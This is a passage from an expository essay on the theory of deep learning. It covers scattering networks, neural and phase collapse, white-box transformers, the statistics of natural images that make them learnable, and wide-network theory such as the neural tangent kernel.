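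ResNet-18 is also a modest baseline. *Compressing the Input for CNNs with the First-Order Scattering Transform* (2018) lists an accuracy of 76.1 per cent for ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters and is therefore closer in size to the scattering network. That is an error of 23.9 per cent, about six points lower than the scattering network's. ViT-5, a 2026 network trained on ImageNet alone, has an error of 14.0 per cent, less than half the scattering network's. Some of this difference may come from better training methods rather than better architecture. Still, the design with the clearest mathematics matches an ordinary network from 2015, and trained networks have improved considerably since then.

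### Separation and concentration

Zarka, Guth and Mallat use the Fisher ratio to describe what their layers do. Each class has an average representation, and individual images scatter around it. The Fisher ratio is the average squared distance of the class averages from the overall average, measured in units of that scatter. If two classes have averages of +2 and −2 and each has a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 4. A layer can raise it by moving the averages apart (separation) or by reducing the scatter (concentration).

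Separation matters because objects can appear anywhere in a photograph. The average of all the dog pictures in CIFAR-10 is nearly a uniform patch of colour, and so is the average of all the cat pictures. Suppose one wavelet's response averages zero for two classes, but has a standard deviation of 1 for one and 3 for the other. No weighted sum can tell them apart. After a rectifier, the averages are about 0.4 and 1.2, and a weighted sum can use that difference to tell the classes apart.

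Zarka, Guth and Mallat proved that this step never worsens the result if every filter is paired with its negative. The rectified responses to a filter and its negative differ by the original response, so a weighted sum can always recover it. The guarantee does not cover the projections, which discard information.

For concentration, they proved that soft-thresholding greatly reduces the scatter within each class and hardly moves the class averages, if each class is a mixture of Gaussian clouds whose centres have only a few large coordinates. They admit their bounds are too loose to predict the Fisher ratio. They also did not show that photographs meet this condition, and test 1 would require them to show it.

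The measurements broadly agree with the account. On new ImageNet images, the ratio rose from 2 for fixed scattering to 18 with projections and 51 with soft-thresholding. But the ratio does not reliably predict accuracy, because the thresholded rectifier had a lower ratio (44) than soft-thresholding and also a lower error.

Zarka, Guth and Mallat also prove that networks with one intermediate layer and no learned thresholds are not universal approximators. On some smooth problems, these networks err at least a quarter of the time, however many units they have. On CIFAR-10, however, such a network had an error of 26.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent of a similar network with learned thresholds. They conclude that universal approximation may not explain the performance of networks on images.

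### Neural collapse

Ordinary trained networks also concentrate their classes. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho showed that if training continues after a network has fitted its training set, the last layer gives all images of a class nearly the same representation, an effect they called neural collapse. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the scatter within each class shrinks steadily through the earlier layers of most networks tested. A trained network therefore appears to do gradually what Zarka, Guth and Mallat built into theirs.

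However, we can learn little about recognition from collapse on the training images. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that collapse is the best solution for a network flexible enough to give each training image any representation. These proofs don't depend on the content of the images, so they would apply equally to random labels, from which networks learn nothing useful. Collapse on new images would be more informative. Han (2022), in *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks*, reports that it occurs there too, but much more slowly.

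Collapse also does not always happen. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small network trained on MNIST with strong weight decay never reached the criterion for collapse, and a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) did not reach it either in three attempts. The paper attributes the CIFAR-100 failures to its own training procedure.

### Phase collapse

The rectifier in the 2020 scattering network does several things at once, so the network's accuracy does not show which one matters. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021) separated two of them in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*. A wavelet's response has an amplitude, which measures how strongly a detail is present, and a phase, which gives the position of its crests. Thresholding reduces the amplitude and keeps the phase, while the modulus keeps the amplitude and discards the phase.

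Thresholding and discarding phase go with different explanations of why networks work. Thresholding should remove irrelevant variation if it consists of many small responses, while discarding the phase should remove it if it consists mostly of small movements. Guth and colleagues found that a network that discards phases at every layer reaches the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, whereas networks that repeatedly threshold amplitudes and keep the phases do markedly worse. They call discarding phases, or phase collapse, both sufficient and necessary for that accuracy, though the evidence for necessity is experimental and covers only the alternatives they tried.

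The result is evidence for symmetry over sparsity, and against the leading role that the 2020 account gave to thresholding. The network is also simpler. According to Guth, it has 11 layers, and its only learned parts are the final classifier and the matrices that mix channels. What those matrices contain is still an open question.

### White-box networks

The computer scientist Yi Ma and his co-workers derive the layers of a network from a goal, not from the symmetries of images. The goal is a representation in which each group of similar inputs is compact and different groups point in different directions. To measure this, they use the coding rate, roughly the number of bits needed to store a set of points to a given precision. Points that spread in many directions need more bits than points near a line or plane. The rate reduction, ΔR, is the rate for all points together minus the rate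 when each group is stored separately.

As Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, explain, a network called ReduNet increases ΔR a little at each layer:

zₗ₊₁ ≈ zₗ + η∇ΔR(zₗ)

Here zₗ is the representation at layer l. The formula is a gradient step like those in training, but it changes an image's representation instead of the network's parameters. Each ResNet layer also adds a correction to its input, so the formula offers a reason for a design that engineers had found by experiment. But Yu and colleagues concede that direct implementations of ReduNet have not been competitive on large real-world tasks.

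Their next design, CRATE, resembles a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models and many image models. An image transformer cuts the image into patches and alternates two steps. In the attention step, each patch's representation takes in information from related patches. In the other, a small network processes each patch separately. Yu and colleagues add to the rate reduction objective a preference for sparse representations, which have few non-zero values. Attention then corresponds to an approximate gradient step that compresses the representation, and the small network corresponds to a step that makes it sparse.

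The shorter paper that introduced CRATE, also titled *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), calls the network's performance on ImageNet strong, but says the design uses the most basic choices possible and does not try to compete with the best transformers. Yu and colleagues also describe the gap between theory and practice as equally "dire" for every theoretical framework yet proposed for deep networks.

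CRATE is weaker evidence for test 3 than its derivation suggests. Transformers date from 2017, and Yu and colleagues say that they generalised their objective so that its gradient step would resemble a transformer layer. The theory was therefore adjusted to reproduce a successful design and did not predict it. Its account of the decoder, the network that turns a representation back into an image, comes closer to a prediction because it specifies how to build a component that engineers usually choose by trial and error. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), Buchanan, Pai and colleagues extend the programme into a textbook and argue that ResNets, convolutional networks and transformers can all be interpreted as step-by-step compression.

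Even a complete derivation of a network's layers would not explain its parameters. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues point out that such an interpretation applies equally to every setting of the parameters, so it cannot show what a particular trained network has learned.

### A texture classifier that starts from an algorithm

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues tried to preserve the meaning of a network's parameters through training. They treated a photograph of a texture as one sample from a random process whose statistics are the same everywhere, as in a stretch of sand. Averages over a large enough picture then approximate the averages of the process, and the scattering transform computes such averages. They built a convolutional network whose starting parameters compute the scattering transform exactly, then trained it on labelled pictures with a penalty that grew as the parameters moved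 away from their starting values.

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues also proved a bound for this procedure. They use it to guide design and do not calculate its value for their networks. Under the bound, the gap between training and true error is at most about a constant times R/√M, where R is the distance the parameters move and M is the number of training images. Halving the distance therefore lowers the bound as much as quadrupling the number of images. The bound assumes that small changes to the parameters have a limited effect on the output.

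They compared four networks on four image collections: DTD (textures), EuroSAT (satellite images), MINC-2500 (materials in everyday photographs) and SuroTex (a large texture collection). The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over repeated runs, for networks trained on the smallest share of the training images that they used and on all of them. The fine-tuned network in the table had no penalty.

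| Collection and share of images | Fixed scattering | Same design, random start | Fine-tuned from scattering | Design of Zarka, Guth and Mallat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 10% | 17.2 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| DTD, all | 35.4 | 34.1 | 43.3 | 21.9 |
| EuroSAT, 0.5% | 27.8 | 45.4 | 64.8 | 43.9 |
| EuroSAT, all | 87.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 |
| MINC-2500, 0.2% | 9.0 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 15.0 |
| MINC-2500, all | 40.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 69.6 |
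| SuroTex, 2% | 34.7 | 49.0 | 60.1 | 55.8 |
| SuroTex, all | 94.6 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.5 |

The mathematical starting point helps most when images are scarce. On EuroSAT, it added 19 points with 0.5 per cent of the images and 2.5 points with all of them. With enough examples, a network that starts from random filters almost catches up, as a supporter of the empirical view would expect.

The penalty helped less than the starting point. It narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, as the bound predicts, but mostly by lowering training accuracy. On all of MINC-2500, the strongest penalty cut the gap from 20.2 points to 3.0, but test accuracy also fell, from 57.2 to 50.0 per cent. The fine-tuned network did best without a penalty on the full version of every dataset. The penalty did keep the filters close to wavelets, which is useful for working out what algorithm the trained network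 uses.

On MINC-2500, the collection least like pure texture, the design of Zarka, Guth and Mallat beat the fine-tuned network when training used at least 1 per cent of the images. Their design keeps its wavelets fixed but learns how to mix the channels, and nobody yet has a theory of that mixing.

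## What makes natural images learnable?

The scattering transform builds in one fact about photographs, that small shifts and distortions rarely change what they show. Learned parts improve on it so much that photographs must have other regularities too. Some physicists expect these regularities to follow from the laws that govern the scene. Other researchers have measured them, or have changed the training images and observed how networks respond.

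### The argument from physics

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) note in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that there are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 possible values per pixel. A table listing the probability that each image shows a cat would need that many entries, a number with more than 2.4 million digits. Networks estimate this probability with thousands or millions of parameters, so the functions that matter must be a tiny and simple subset of all possible ones.

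To explain why, they turn the problem round and ask how probable each picture x is if we already know the label y. They take the negative logarithm of that probability, H_y(x) = −ln p(x | y), which measures how surprising the picture would be for that label. Bayes' theorem then gives

probability of label y, given picture x ∝ p(y) · exp(−H_y(x))

A network that can compute H for every label needs only one more standard step to give the right probabilities. Physicists call H the Hamiltonian, a function that gives the energy of a system, and most Hamiltonians in physics are simple.

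A sound recording shows how much this simplicity reduces the number of coefficients. Let x be 1,000 air pressure readings from a microphone, and let H be a polynomial whose terms each multiply at most two readings. H has 501,501 coefficients. If things directly affect only what is next to them (locality), each reading is multiplied only by itself or its neighbours, and 3,000 coefficients remain. If the same coefficients also apply at every moment (symmetry), three remain, plus a constant. Lin and colleagues also prove that four units can multiply two numbers as accurately as we like, so a small network can compute such a polynomial.

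Their argument for depth is based on how data are generated. In their example, a choice between cat and dog determines the animal's colour, shape and posture. These determine a two-dimensional image, which a random process then moves, resizes and places on a background. Each step depends only on the result of the one before. They prove that an ideal observer can undo such a chain one step at a time without losing any of the image's information about the label. The best classifier is therefore a chain of functions, one for each step, as compositional sparsity requires.

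Lin and colleagues call the cat-and-dog example deliberately oversimplified, and it differs greatly from real photographs. They concede that if we discard some variables of a simple system, or see them only through some complicated function, what remains is usually a mess. A camera does both, since it records only the light from the front surfaces of things. The Hamiltonian for the pixels may therefore be complicated even if the one for the atoms is simple.

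Object categories are even further from the physics. The standard model of particle physics has 32 parameters, and Lin and colleagues say that these define the probability distribution of a megapixel image of a galaxy. But the parameters don't distinguish dogs from wolves, or one breed of dog from another. For drawings, Lin and colleagues cite the short instruction "draw a cute kitten" and suggest that artists' brains store a modest amount of information about cats. That amount is small compared with a number with 2.4 million digits, but so are a network's billion parameters. The argument therefore doesn't show whether a short theory could describe photographs or whether that would take a billion fitted details.

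It also concerns which functions a network can represent, not which it can learn. An encryption machine obeys the same local physical laws as the objects in natural images and works in simple steps, but if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn its behavior from examples.

### Hassabis's conjecture

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Demis Hassabis (2024), the head of Google DeepMind, conjectured that any pattern in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", where "classical" means one that runs on an ordinary computer instead of a quantum one. His main example was DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A typical protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, yet it folds within milliseconds, and AlphaFold learned to predict the result from about 170,000 known structures.

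Hassabis explained the reasoning in a July 2025 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Evolution shaped living things, weathering shaped mountains, and only stable planetary orbits lasted. If everything around us has come through this "survival of the stablest", it is not random, and a network may be able to learn its pattern. Hassabis allowed that factoring large numbers may have no pattern to learn, and that chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow into large ones, could be hard to model. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a later published conversation, words the claim more cautiously, applying it to "most natural systems" and only with a "maybe".

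Encryption programs also run quickly on ordinary computers, but their output may have no pattern that anyone could learn efficiently. The conjecture therefore needs to be restricted by a property that natural processes have and these programs lack. Survival is a plausible source of such a property, but test 1 requires one that can be measured, and Hassabis has not defined one.

A theorem in *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner may not need to model nature. In its setting, an unknown program produces a sequence of T inputs in a limited time, and each input can depend on earlier ones in any way. The learner guesses a yes-or-no label for each input and then sees the true label, which follows a fixed rule from a known class of VC dimension d. The paper gives a single algorithm whose share of mistakes falls towards zero as T grows, whatever the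 program. The algorithm draws practice sequences from one artificial source that gives some weight to everything any such program could produce.

This supports a weaker version of the conjecture, in which only the labels have to be predictable. Voitovych and colleagues acknowledge that the processes may remain unlearnable. The running time also grows roughly as T^d for T inputs and a VC dimension of d, so 1,000 inputs and a VC dimension of 100 imply about 10³⁰⁰ steps, and the networks in use have far larger VC dimensions than that. The theorem also assumes that someone has already chosen a small class of rules containing the right one, which is most of the problem for photographs.

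### Regularities in photographs

Researchers have measured properties of photographs without any reference to networks. Field (1987) argued against presuming that images of the natural environment are random patterns, because they share consistent statistics. The best known of these comes from the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a spatial frequency (how many times it repeats across the picture) and a power (the square of its strength). Across natural scenes, power falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency. *Multiscale relevance of natural images* (2023) reports an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 for parts of a photograph of the Okavango Delta in Botswana. In *Pattern theory* (2002), the mathematician David Mumford notes that the exponent varies from image to image but its magnitude clusters around 2.

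An inverse-square law means that a wave with twice the frequency has a quarter of the power. But there are four times as many waves with 20 to 40 repeats as with 10 to 20, so both bands have the same total power. Coarse and fine detail therefore contribute equal power, and an enlarged piece of a photograph has about the same statistics as the whole.

The power law leaves out most of what we see. Random noise with the same spectrum looks like sand or distant clouds. Photographs differ from such noise because they contain edges. Ruderman and Bialek showed this in 1993 by passing pictures of natural scenes through a small filter that compares neighbouring patches. Most responses were close to zero, but large ones were much more common than in noise. The distribution fell off exponentially over nearly four powers of ten in probability. In a distribution that is exponential on both sides, about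 one response in 1,200 is more than five standard deviations from the average, compared with one in 1.7 million for Gaussian noise. Edges are therefore sparse, meaning that a few strong responses hold much of the information.

Edges arise largely because objects hide each other. In the dead leaves model, a computer drops opaque shapes at random positions, one on top of another, until they cover the picture. *Ideal Observer for Segmentation of Dead Leaves Images* (2025) describes an earlier finding that these pictures share the statistics of natural images if the shapes are circles and the number of circles of radius r falls as 1/r³. The paper *The dead leaves model* also links the excess of strong responses to occlusion.

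Researchers once thought that occlusion also explained the power law, but simulations described in *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) showed that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Partly transparent shapes still produce a power law if their sizes follow one, and opaque shapes whose sizes don't follow one may not. Anyone who reasons from a regularity in photographs back to its physical cause can therefore easily pick the wrong one.

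### How many ways can a photograph vary?

A stronger claim is that photographs lie on or near a surface with few dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated that number from the distances between images in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. In m dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r^m. If doubling r gives eight times as many neighbours, the surface is three-dimensional near that point, since 2³ = 8.

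Pope and colleagues tested the method on an image generator with all but ten of its inputs fixed, so its pictures could vary in at most ten ways. The estimates settled near ten. The team then applied the method to real image collections. The range in the table comes from using between 3 and 20 neighbours per image, and the last column gives the number of points in a grid with two values per dimension.

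| Collection | Numbers per image | Estimated dimensions | Training images | Points in a two-value grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 | 60,000 | 128 to 8,192 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 50,000 | 8,192 to 67 million |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 1.28 million | 67 million to 8.8 trillion |

The estimates are thousands of times smaller than the number of pixel values for ImageNet, and roughly 60 to 240 times smaller for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which makes the curse of dimensionality far milder but does not remove it. Only MNIST and, on the lowest estimate, CIFAR-10 have more training images than even this crude grid has points. ImageNet would need at least 50 times as many images as it has. If networks recognise its photographs by filling in between dense examples, as Hasson and colleagues propose, something besides low dimension must help make the examples dense enough.

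Pope and colleagues also tested whether the dimension affects learning. They generated pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs and trained a ResNet-18 to tell them apart. With more free inputs, the network needed more examples to reach the same error. Changing the width of the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels made almost no difference. This second result is not very surprising, because their resizing method only copies or drops pixels and so adds no detail.

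Real photographs followed the same order less closely. Some datasets swapped ranks when there were few training examples, and Pope and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is not the only property that matters. Their estimator also assumes that images are spread evenly over small neighbourhoods, and nobody knows whether photographs are.

### Many slices of a picture are enough

In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) found that almost every slice of an image contains information about its label. This is true even though images vary mostly in a few directions. In CIFAR-10, five directions out of 3,072 account for 90 per cent of the variation. They cut each image into slices, for example by keeping only one band of frequencies, and trained a separate network on each slice.

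On ImageNet, networks given only one frequency band of each image reached an accuracy above 60 per cent, whichever band was used. The band with radial frequencies of 30 to 45 gave more than 65 per cent, although people cannot recognise the objects in pictures reduced to it. On CIFAR-10, even the components that vary least across images gave 20 per cent, twice the rate of guessing. Random sets of frequencies also worked. Ramesh and colleagues saw the same pattern in estimating depth and motion from video and in dividing scenes into objects. In sound, quickly varying features could still be used to tell apart bird songs, macaque calls and spoken digits, although the researchers had expected these features to be less useful.

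To check that this was not specific to networks, they used the distances between images to estimate each slice's mutual information with the label, which measures how much knowing the slice reduces uncertainty about the label. Every slice had considerably more information about the true labels than about shuffled ones, and much of that information was the same across slices.

Redundancy makes learning easier than the number of pixels suggests, because training succeeds if it finds any one of many sufficient sets of clues. As a result, high accuracy does not reveal which clues a network uses. When Ramesh and colleagues trained networks on whole pictures and tested them on slices, the networks relied mainly on the slices with the most variation, even though the others also held useful information.

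### Amplitudes first, phases later

The power spectrum is the simplest of these regularities to state, and researchers can remove it from images to see whether networks need it. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) did this in theory and in experiments in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*. A picture is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (the square root of its power) and a phase (the position of its crests). If the statistics of the images are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine how each pair of pixels varies together. The phases determine everything else, including where waves line up to form an edge. If we combine the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, we see a noisy bird.

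Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. During training, they tested it on altered patches that kept their own amplitudes but had phases from the other material. Early on, the network did equally well on the original and altered patches, so it was using only amplitudes. Later it did worse on the altered ones, which means it had begun to use phases.

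They then built an artificial task in which only a phase can help. Each input is a list of N numbers. The first class is random noise. The second is the same noise, except that one wave's phase φ becomes

φ + ε sin φ + U

where ε is a fixed number and U is 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random. The sine term makes some phases more common than others. The random quarter-turns hide this from simple statistics, so that both classes have the same averages and the same correlation between every pair of numbers. They differ only in statistics that involve four numbers at a time.

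The learner is a single unit with weights w, which takes one step of gradient descent on each new example and never sees an example twice. Let α and β be the overlaps between w and the two directions that matter, the cosine and sine waves at the altered frequency. Suppose first that the inputs are whitened, which means that all waves have the same average power. Near the start of training, the average loss is then

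L ≈ 1 − c₁(α⁴ + β⁴) + c₂α²β²

with constants c₁ and c₂. In N dimensions, a random starting direction has overlaps of about 1/√N, and the slope of the loss is proportional to their cube, or about N^(−3/2). A rough count shows how hard it is to find such a slope. The gradient from a single example is random, with a size of about 1 in the relevant direction, and averaging over n examples reduces the randomness to about 1/√n. It drops below the slope only when n reaches about N³.

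Ricci and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the unit's weights stay unrelated to the two directions if there are far fewer than N³ examples, and line up with them if there are far more than N³ log² N.

Unlike whitened images, photographs have much more power at low frequencies. If the altered wave is one of the strong ones, with a variance of about √N instead of 1, the useful part of the loss is multiplied by about N and starts at 1/N instead of 1/N². Earlier theory showed that in comparable problems with a starting signal of that size, gradient descent needs only about N examples, up to logarithmic factors. Ricci and colleagues only conjecture this near-linear rate because they did not calculate the random part of the unit's movement. They also replaced the full power law with a few strong waves among many equal ones.

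For N = 1,000, the two rates are about a billion and a thousand examples. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, but the difference is large enough to matter for real images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so N³ is about 29 billion, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

A simulation with N = 300 shows how the strong waves help. Six waves were strong, and one of them had the altered phase. The unit first aligned with all six, which took about 100,000 steps. It then dropped the five that did not distinguish the classes, and the loss began to fall after about a million steps. Networks learn staircase functions similarly, except that the easy term in a staircase helps predict the label. The strength of the waves does not, because it is the same in both classes.

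To test whether real networks behave this way, Ricci and colleagues trained them on three versions of the same images. The first was unchanged. In the second, they set every amplitude to one, which flattened the spectrum and left only the phases. In the third, they gave the lace patches the amplitudes of the cotton patches, so the amplitudes had a natural spectrum but could not distinguish the classes. On the textures, the network took much longer to start learning from the flattened images than from the originals. It started much sooner with shared natural amplitudes than with flat ones, although in both cases only the phases could separate the classes.

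They repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs sorted into ten broad classes, giving every image the average amplitudes of the training images. Flat amplitudes again delayed the start of learning, and shared natural amplitudes made it start earlier. On CIFAR-100, they replaced every class's amplitudes with those of the first class and saw the same pattern with two common variants of gradient descent, averaged over three runs.

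These runs measure how soon learning starts, so they do not show that a network could never learn from whitened photographs. The theorem covers a single unit that sees each example once, and Danhofer and colleagues have warned that reusing examples can change how many are needed. Even so, the work makes a definite prediction about images from a measurable property, and the prediction held for networks much larger than those in the theory.

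### Training on pictures that nobody photographed

If such regularities are most of what makes photographs learnable, artificial pictures with the same regularities should be good substitutes. Achddou, Gousseau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VibrantLeaves* on denoising, the removal of random noise from a picture. They added irregular shapes, simple textures, blur and perspective to the dead leaves model, and trained standard denoising networks on the resulting pictures.

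The table shows how well DRUNet, a leading denoising network, denoised real photographs after training on different kinds of image. Quality is measured in decibels, and a drop of one decibel means the squared error is about 26 per cent larger. The mismatch column shows how much the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels differ from those in photographs. The spectrum column gives the exponent with which the spectrum falls as frequency rises.

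| Training images | Mismatch with photographs | Spectrum | Quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 1.43 | 33.91 |
| VibrantLeaves | 0.006 | 1.41 | 33.19 |
| Scenes from the video game GTA V | 0.015 | 1.49 | 33.09 |
| Dead leaves with textures | 0.228 | 0.99 | 31.85 |
| Plain dead leaves | 0.286 | 1.73 | 31.60 |
| Simple solid objects (CleVR) | 0.517 | 1.67 | 31.48 |
| Fractals (FractalDB) | 1.917 | 0.51 | 17.13 |

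Ranking the training images by mismatch gives the same order as ranking them by quality, although plain and textured leaves swap places when the noise is stronger or the network is different. Random shapes with the right statistics trained a denoiser slightly better than detailed city scenes did. They came within 0.72 decibels of photographs, which means a squared error about 18 per cent larger. A denoiser trained on fractals did worse than the noisy pictures themselves, which scored 20.59 decibels. The artificial images still depend partly on real ones, because Achddou and colleagues took the colours from photographs.

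Denoising needs no labels, because the correct answer is the clean picture. Recognition is harder to reproduce with artificial images. Achddou and colleagues report that in 2021 Baradad and co-workers compared sets of artificial images for training classifiers and got the best results from textured dead leaves images and from the output of a constrained image generator.

*Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025) trained a network without labels, using only images drawn by short graphics programs. The network used real images only as a memory, where it looked up the stored images whose internal representations were closest to that of a new one. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, its score for dividing images into objects was within 10 per cent of the scores of networks trained on real data. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the network giving different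 parts of the same object unrelated representations, which led it to look up the wrong images.

Pixel statistics don't show that a wheel and a windscreen belong to the same object, and a network that has seen only abstract shapes has had no chance to learn it. Marr doubted for much the same reason that a single theory could explain how people separate an object from its background.

Some of what a network learns in training may not be specific to images. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025), image transformers trained briefly on data from simple procedures with no visual meaning, and then on photographs as usual. They were more accurate than transformers with other starting points, including ones first trained on the same number of fractal images. Earlier work had found that such data also helps with language, code and mathematics. A general preference for structured input would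 be one answer to test 6, although the transformers here still learned mostly from photographs.

### Shuffled pixels and hierarchies

Another way to change the data is to rearrange the pixels of every picture in the same way. People can no longer recognise the pictures, but no information is lost, because the rearrangement can be reversed. A network in which every unit takes input from every pixel would learn equally well from both versions, because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. Convolutional networks do worse on shuffled pixels, as Lotfi and colleagues found, because they combine neighbouring pixels, which after shuffling usually come from different parts of the original picture.

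A fixed rearrangement of pixels also preserves the distance between any two pictures. Pope and colleagues estimate dimension from those distances alone, so a shuffled collection has the same estimated dimension as the original. The share of variation in each principal direction does not change either. Neither measurement can detect what a convolutional network loses through shuffling. Locality is a separate property of photographs and needs its own measure, such as the entanglement that Alexander and colleagues used.

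Locality is most useful when small parts combine into larger ones. Objects have large components made of smaller ones, as a cat's face has ears and whiskers, and Roberts thinks classification would be hopeless without this hierarchy. Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues formalized this idea in 2023 with their random hierarchy model. In the model, each label can be represented by any of m pairs of large features, each large feature by any of m pairs of smaller ones, and so on through L levels down to the input. These pairs are chosen at random in advance.

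With ten labels, four options per choice (m = 4) and five levels (L = 5), each example has 32 inputs. Producing one takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices, so each label has 4³¹, or about 4.6 billion billion, different examples. Cagnetta, Wyart and colleagues found that a deep network whose layers match the levels needs a number of examples that grows only as the number of labels times m^L, which here is 10 × 4⁵ = 10,240, leaving out constants. With about that many examples, the link between a single pair of inputs and the label stands out from chance. The network can then learn that pairs with the same meaning are interchangeable, treat them as one feature and repeat the process a level higher.

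The method depends on small parts having some link to the label by themselves. Random rules almost always create such a link, but parity does not, because any proper subset of the bits that matter gives no information about the answer. The model therefore replaces a vague difference between photographs and parities with two quantities that researchers could look for in images: how strongly a small patch alone predicts the label, and how much interchangeable detail hides each feature. Researchers choose these quantities in the model, but for photographs the evidence is still indirect, such as the abrupt change that Favero and co-workers predicted and then found in diffusion models.

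### What a theory of the data has to include

The power law, the excess of strong edges and the low intrinsic dimension all meet the first half of test 1, because we can define and measure them without networks. But if we shuffle the labels of CIFAR-10, the images keep the same spectrum, edges and dimension, and a network trained with the shuffled labels does no better than guessing on new images. So no property of the images alone can satisfy test 2. A sufficient condition must also describe how labels depend on images. The mutual information of Ramesh and colleagues and the link between patches and labels in the random hierarchy model both do this.

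On test 2, Ricci and colleagues have both halves of the required argument for one artificial task. They prove that learning is slow without the natural spectrum and partially derive that it is fast with it. However, the labels in this task depend on a single phase, unlike the label of any photograph.

The evidence on test 4 differs by task. Denoisers lose little when random shapes replace photographs, a change that alters every particular but keeps the general statistics. This favours the structural view for denoising. Networks that learned from graphics programs could also arrange photographs sensibly by similarity, but they needed real pictures to connect that arrangement with objects, and they did badly on categories whose parts look different. That part of recognition seems to depend on particulars.

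A theory can rely on measurements and still be mathematical. A physicist can derive a planet's orbit from the law of gravity, but has to measure the strength of gravity and the mass of the sun. Similarly, researchers can prove how quickly a network learns if the spectrum falls with a certain exponent, but they have to measure the exponent from photographs. The exponent could have been different, and it is different in pictures of fractals. The hard part is finding enough such facts. Simon and colleagues, who expect a theory of deep learning to emerge, write that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". One number is enough to describe the spectrum, but the fullest description available of the categories people use is still a large collection of labelled examples.

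## Can theory predict what a trained network will do?

A theorist who cannot yet design a network that matches trained ones can still pass test 3 by predicting how trained networks behave. Simon and colleagues call their programme learning mechanics. They want a mathematics of training that makes numerical predictions experiments could contradict. They take physics as their model, where the ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Physicists derive the law for an infinite number of particles, and it is still accurate for real gases. Similarly, learning mechanics deals with typical networks and with averages over many weights and images.

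### A law of training

The simplest example concerns the learning rate η. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like a bowl with some curvature s. If the parameters are a distance z from the bottom, one step of gradient descent takes them to

new z = (1 − ηs) z

With η = 0.01 and s = 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step lands on the other side of the bottom, half as far away. With s = 250, the factor is −1.5, and every step lands farther out than the last. The boundary is s = 2/η, which is 200 here.

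Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that networks train at the boundary of stability. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates η, computing each gradient from all the training images. The largest curvature of the loss rose until it reached about 2/η and then stayed there. Later work explained that training does not diverge because the parameters' back-and-forth movement pushes them towards flatter regions. Theorists have a less complete account of why the curvature rises.

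The law is accurate, but a network that recognises dogs and one that recognises nothing could both obey it. Simon and colleagues accept this limit and expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to deal with meaning on its own. They also admit that no theory can reliably predict even how steeply a realistic network's error falls as its data, size and computation grow.

### Very wide networks

Theorists can predict much more when a network has a very large number N of units in each layer. A network with one intermediate layer is then

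f(x) = (a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)) / √N

The a's and w's start out random, so the N terms partly cancel and their sum is typically about √N in size. Dividing by √N keeps the output from growing with N.

Suppose training has to change the output by 1. If each unit's weights move by Δ, each unit changes the output by about Δ/√N, and all N units together change it by about √N·Δ. So Δ only needs to be about 1/√N. With a million units, each unit's weights move by about a thousandth. The units respond to images almost exactly as they did at the start, but their small changes add up to the required change in output.

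Because the parameters hardly move, a straight-line approximation is enough:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting setting of the parameters, and ∇f lists how much the output for image x changes with each parameter. The approximation is still a complicated function of the image, but it is linear in the parameters. Training therefore becomes linear regression, and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

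Everything now depends on one measure of similarity between images, the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

It is large when a change of parameters that raises the output for one image also raises it for the other. If the network's output starts at zero and training runs to the end in small steps, its answer for a new image is

f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the training images and the c's are the numbers that make the formula reproduce the training labels. Statisticians call this kernel regression. Nobody has to run gradient descent to find the answer.

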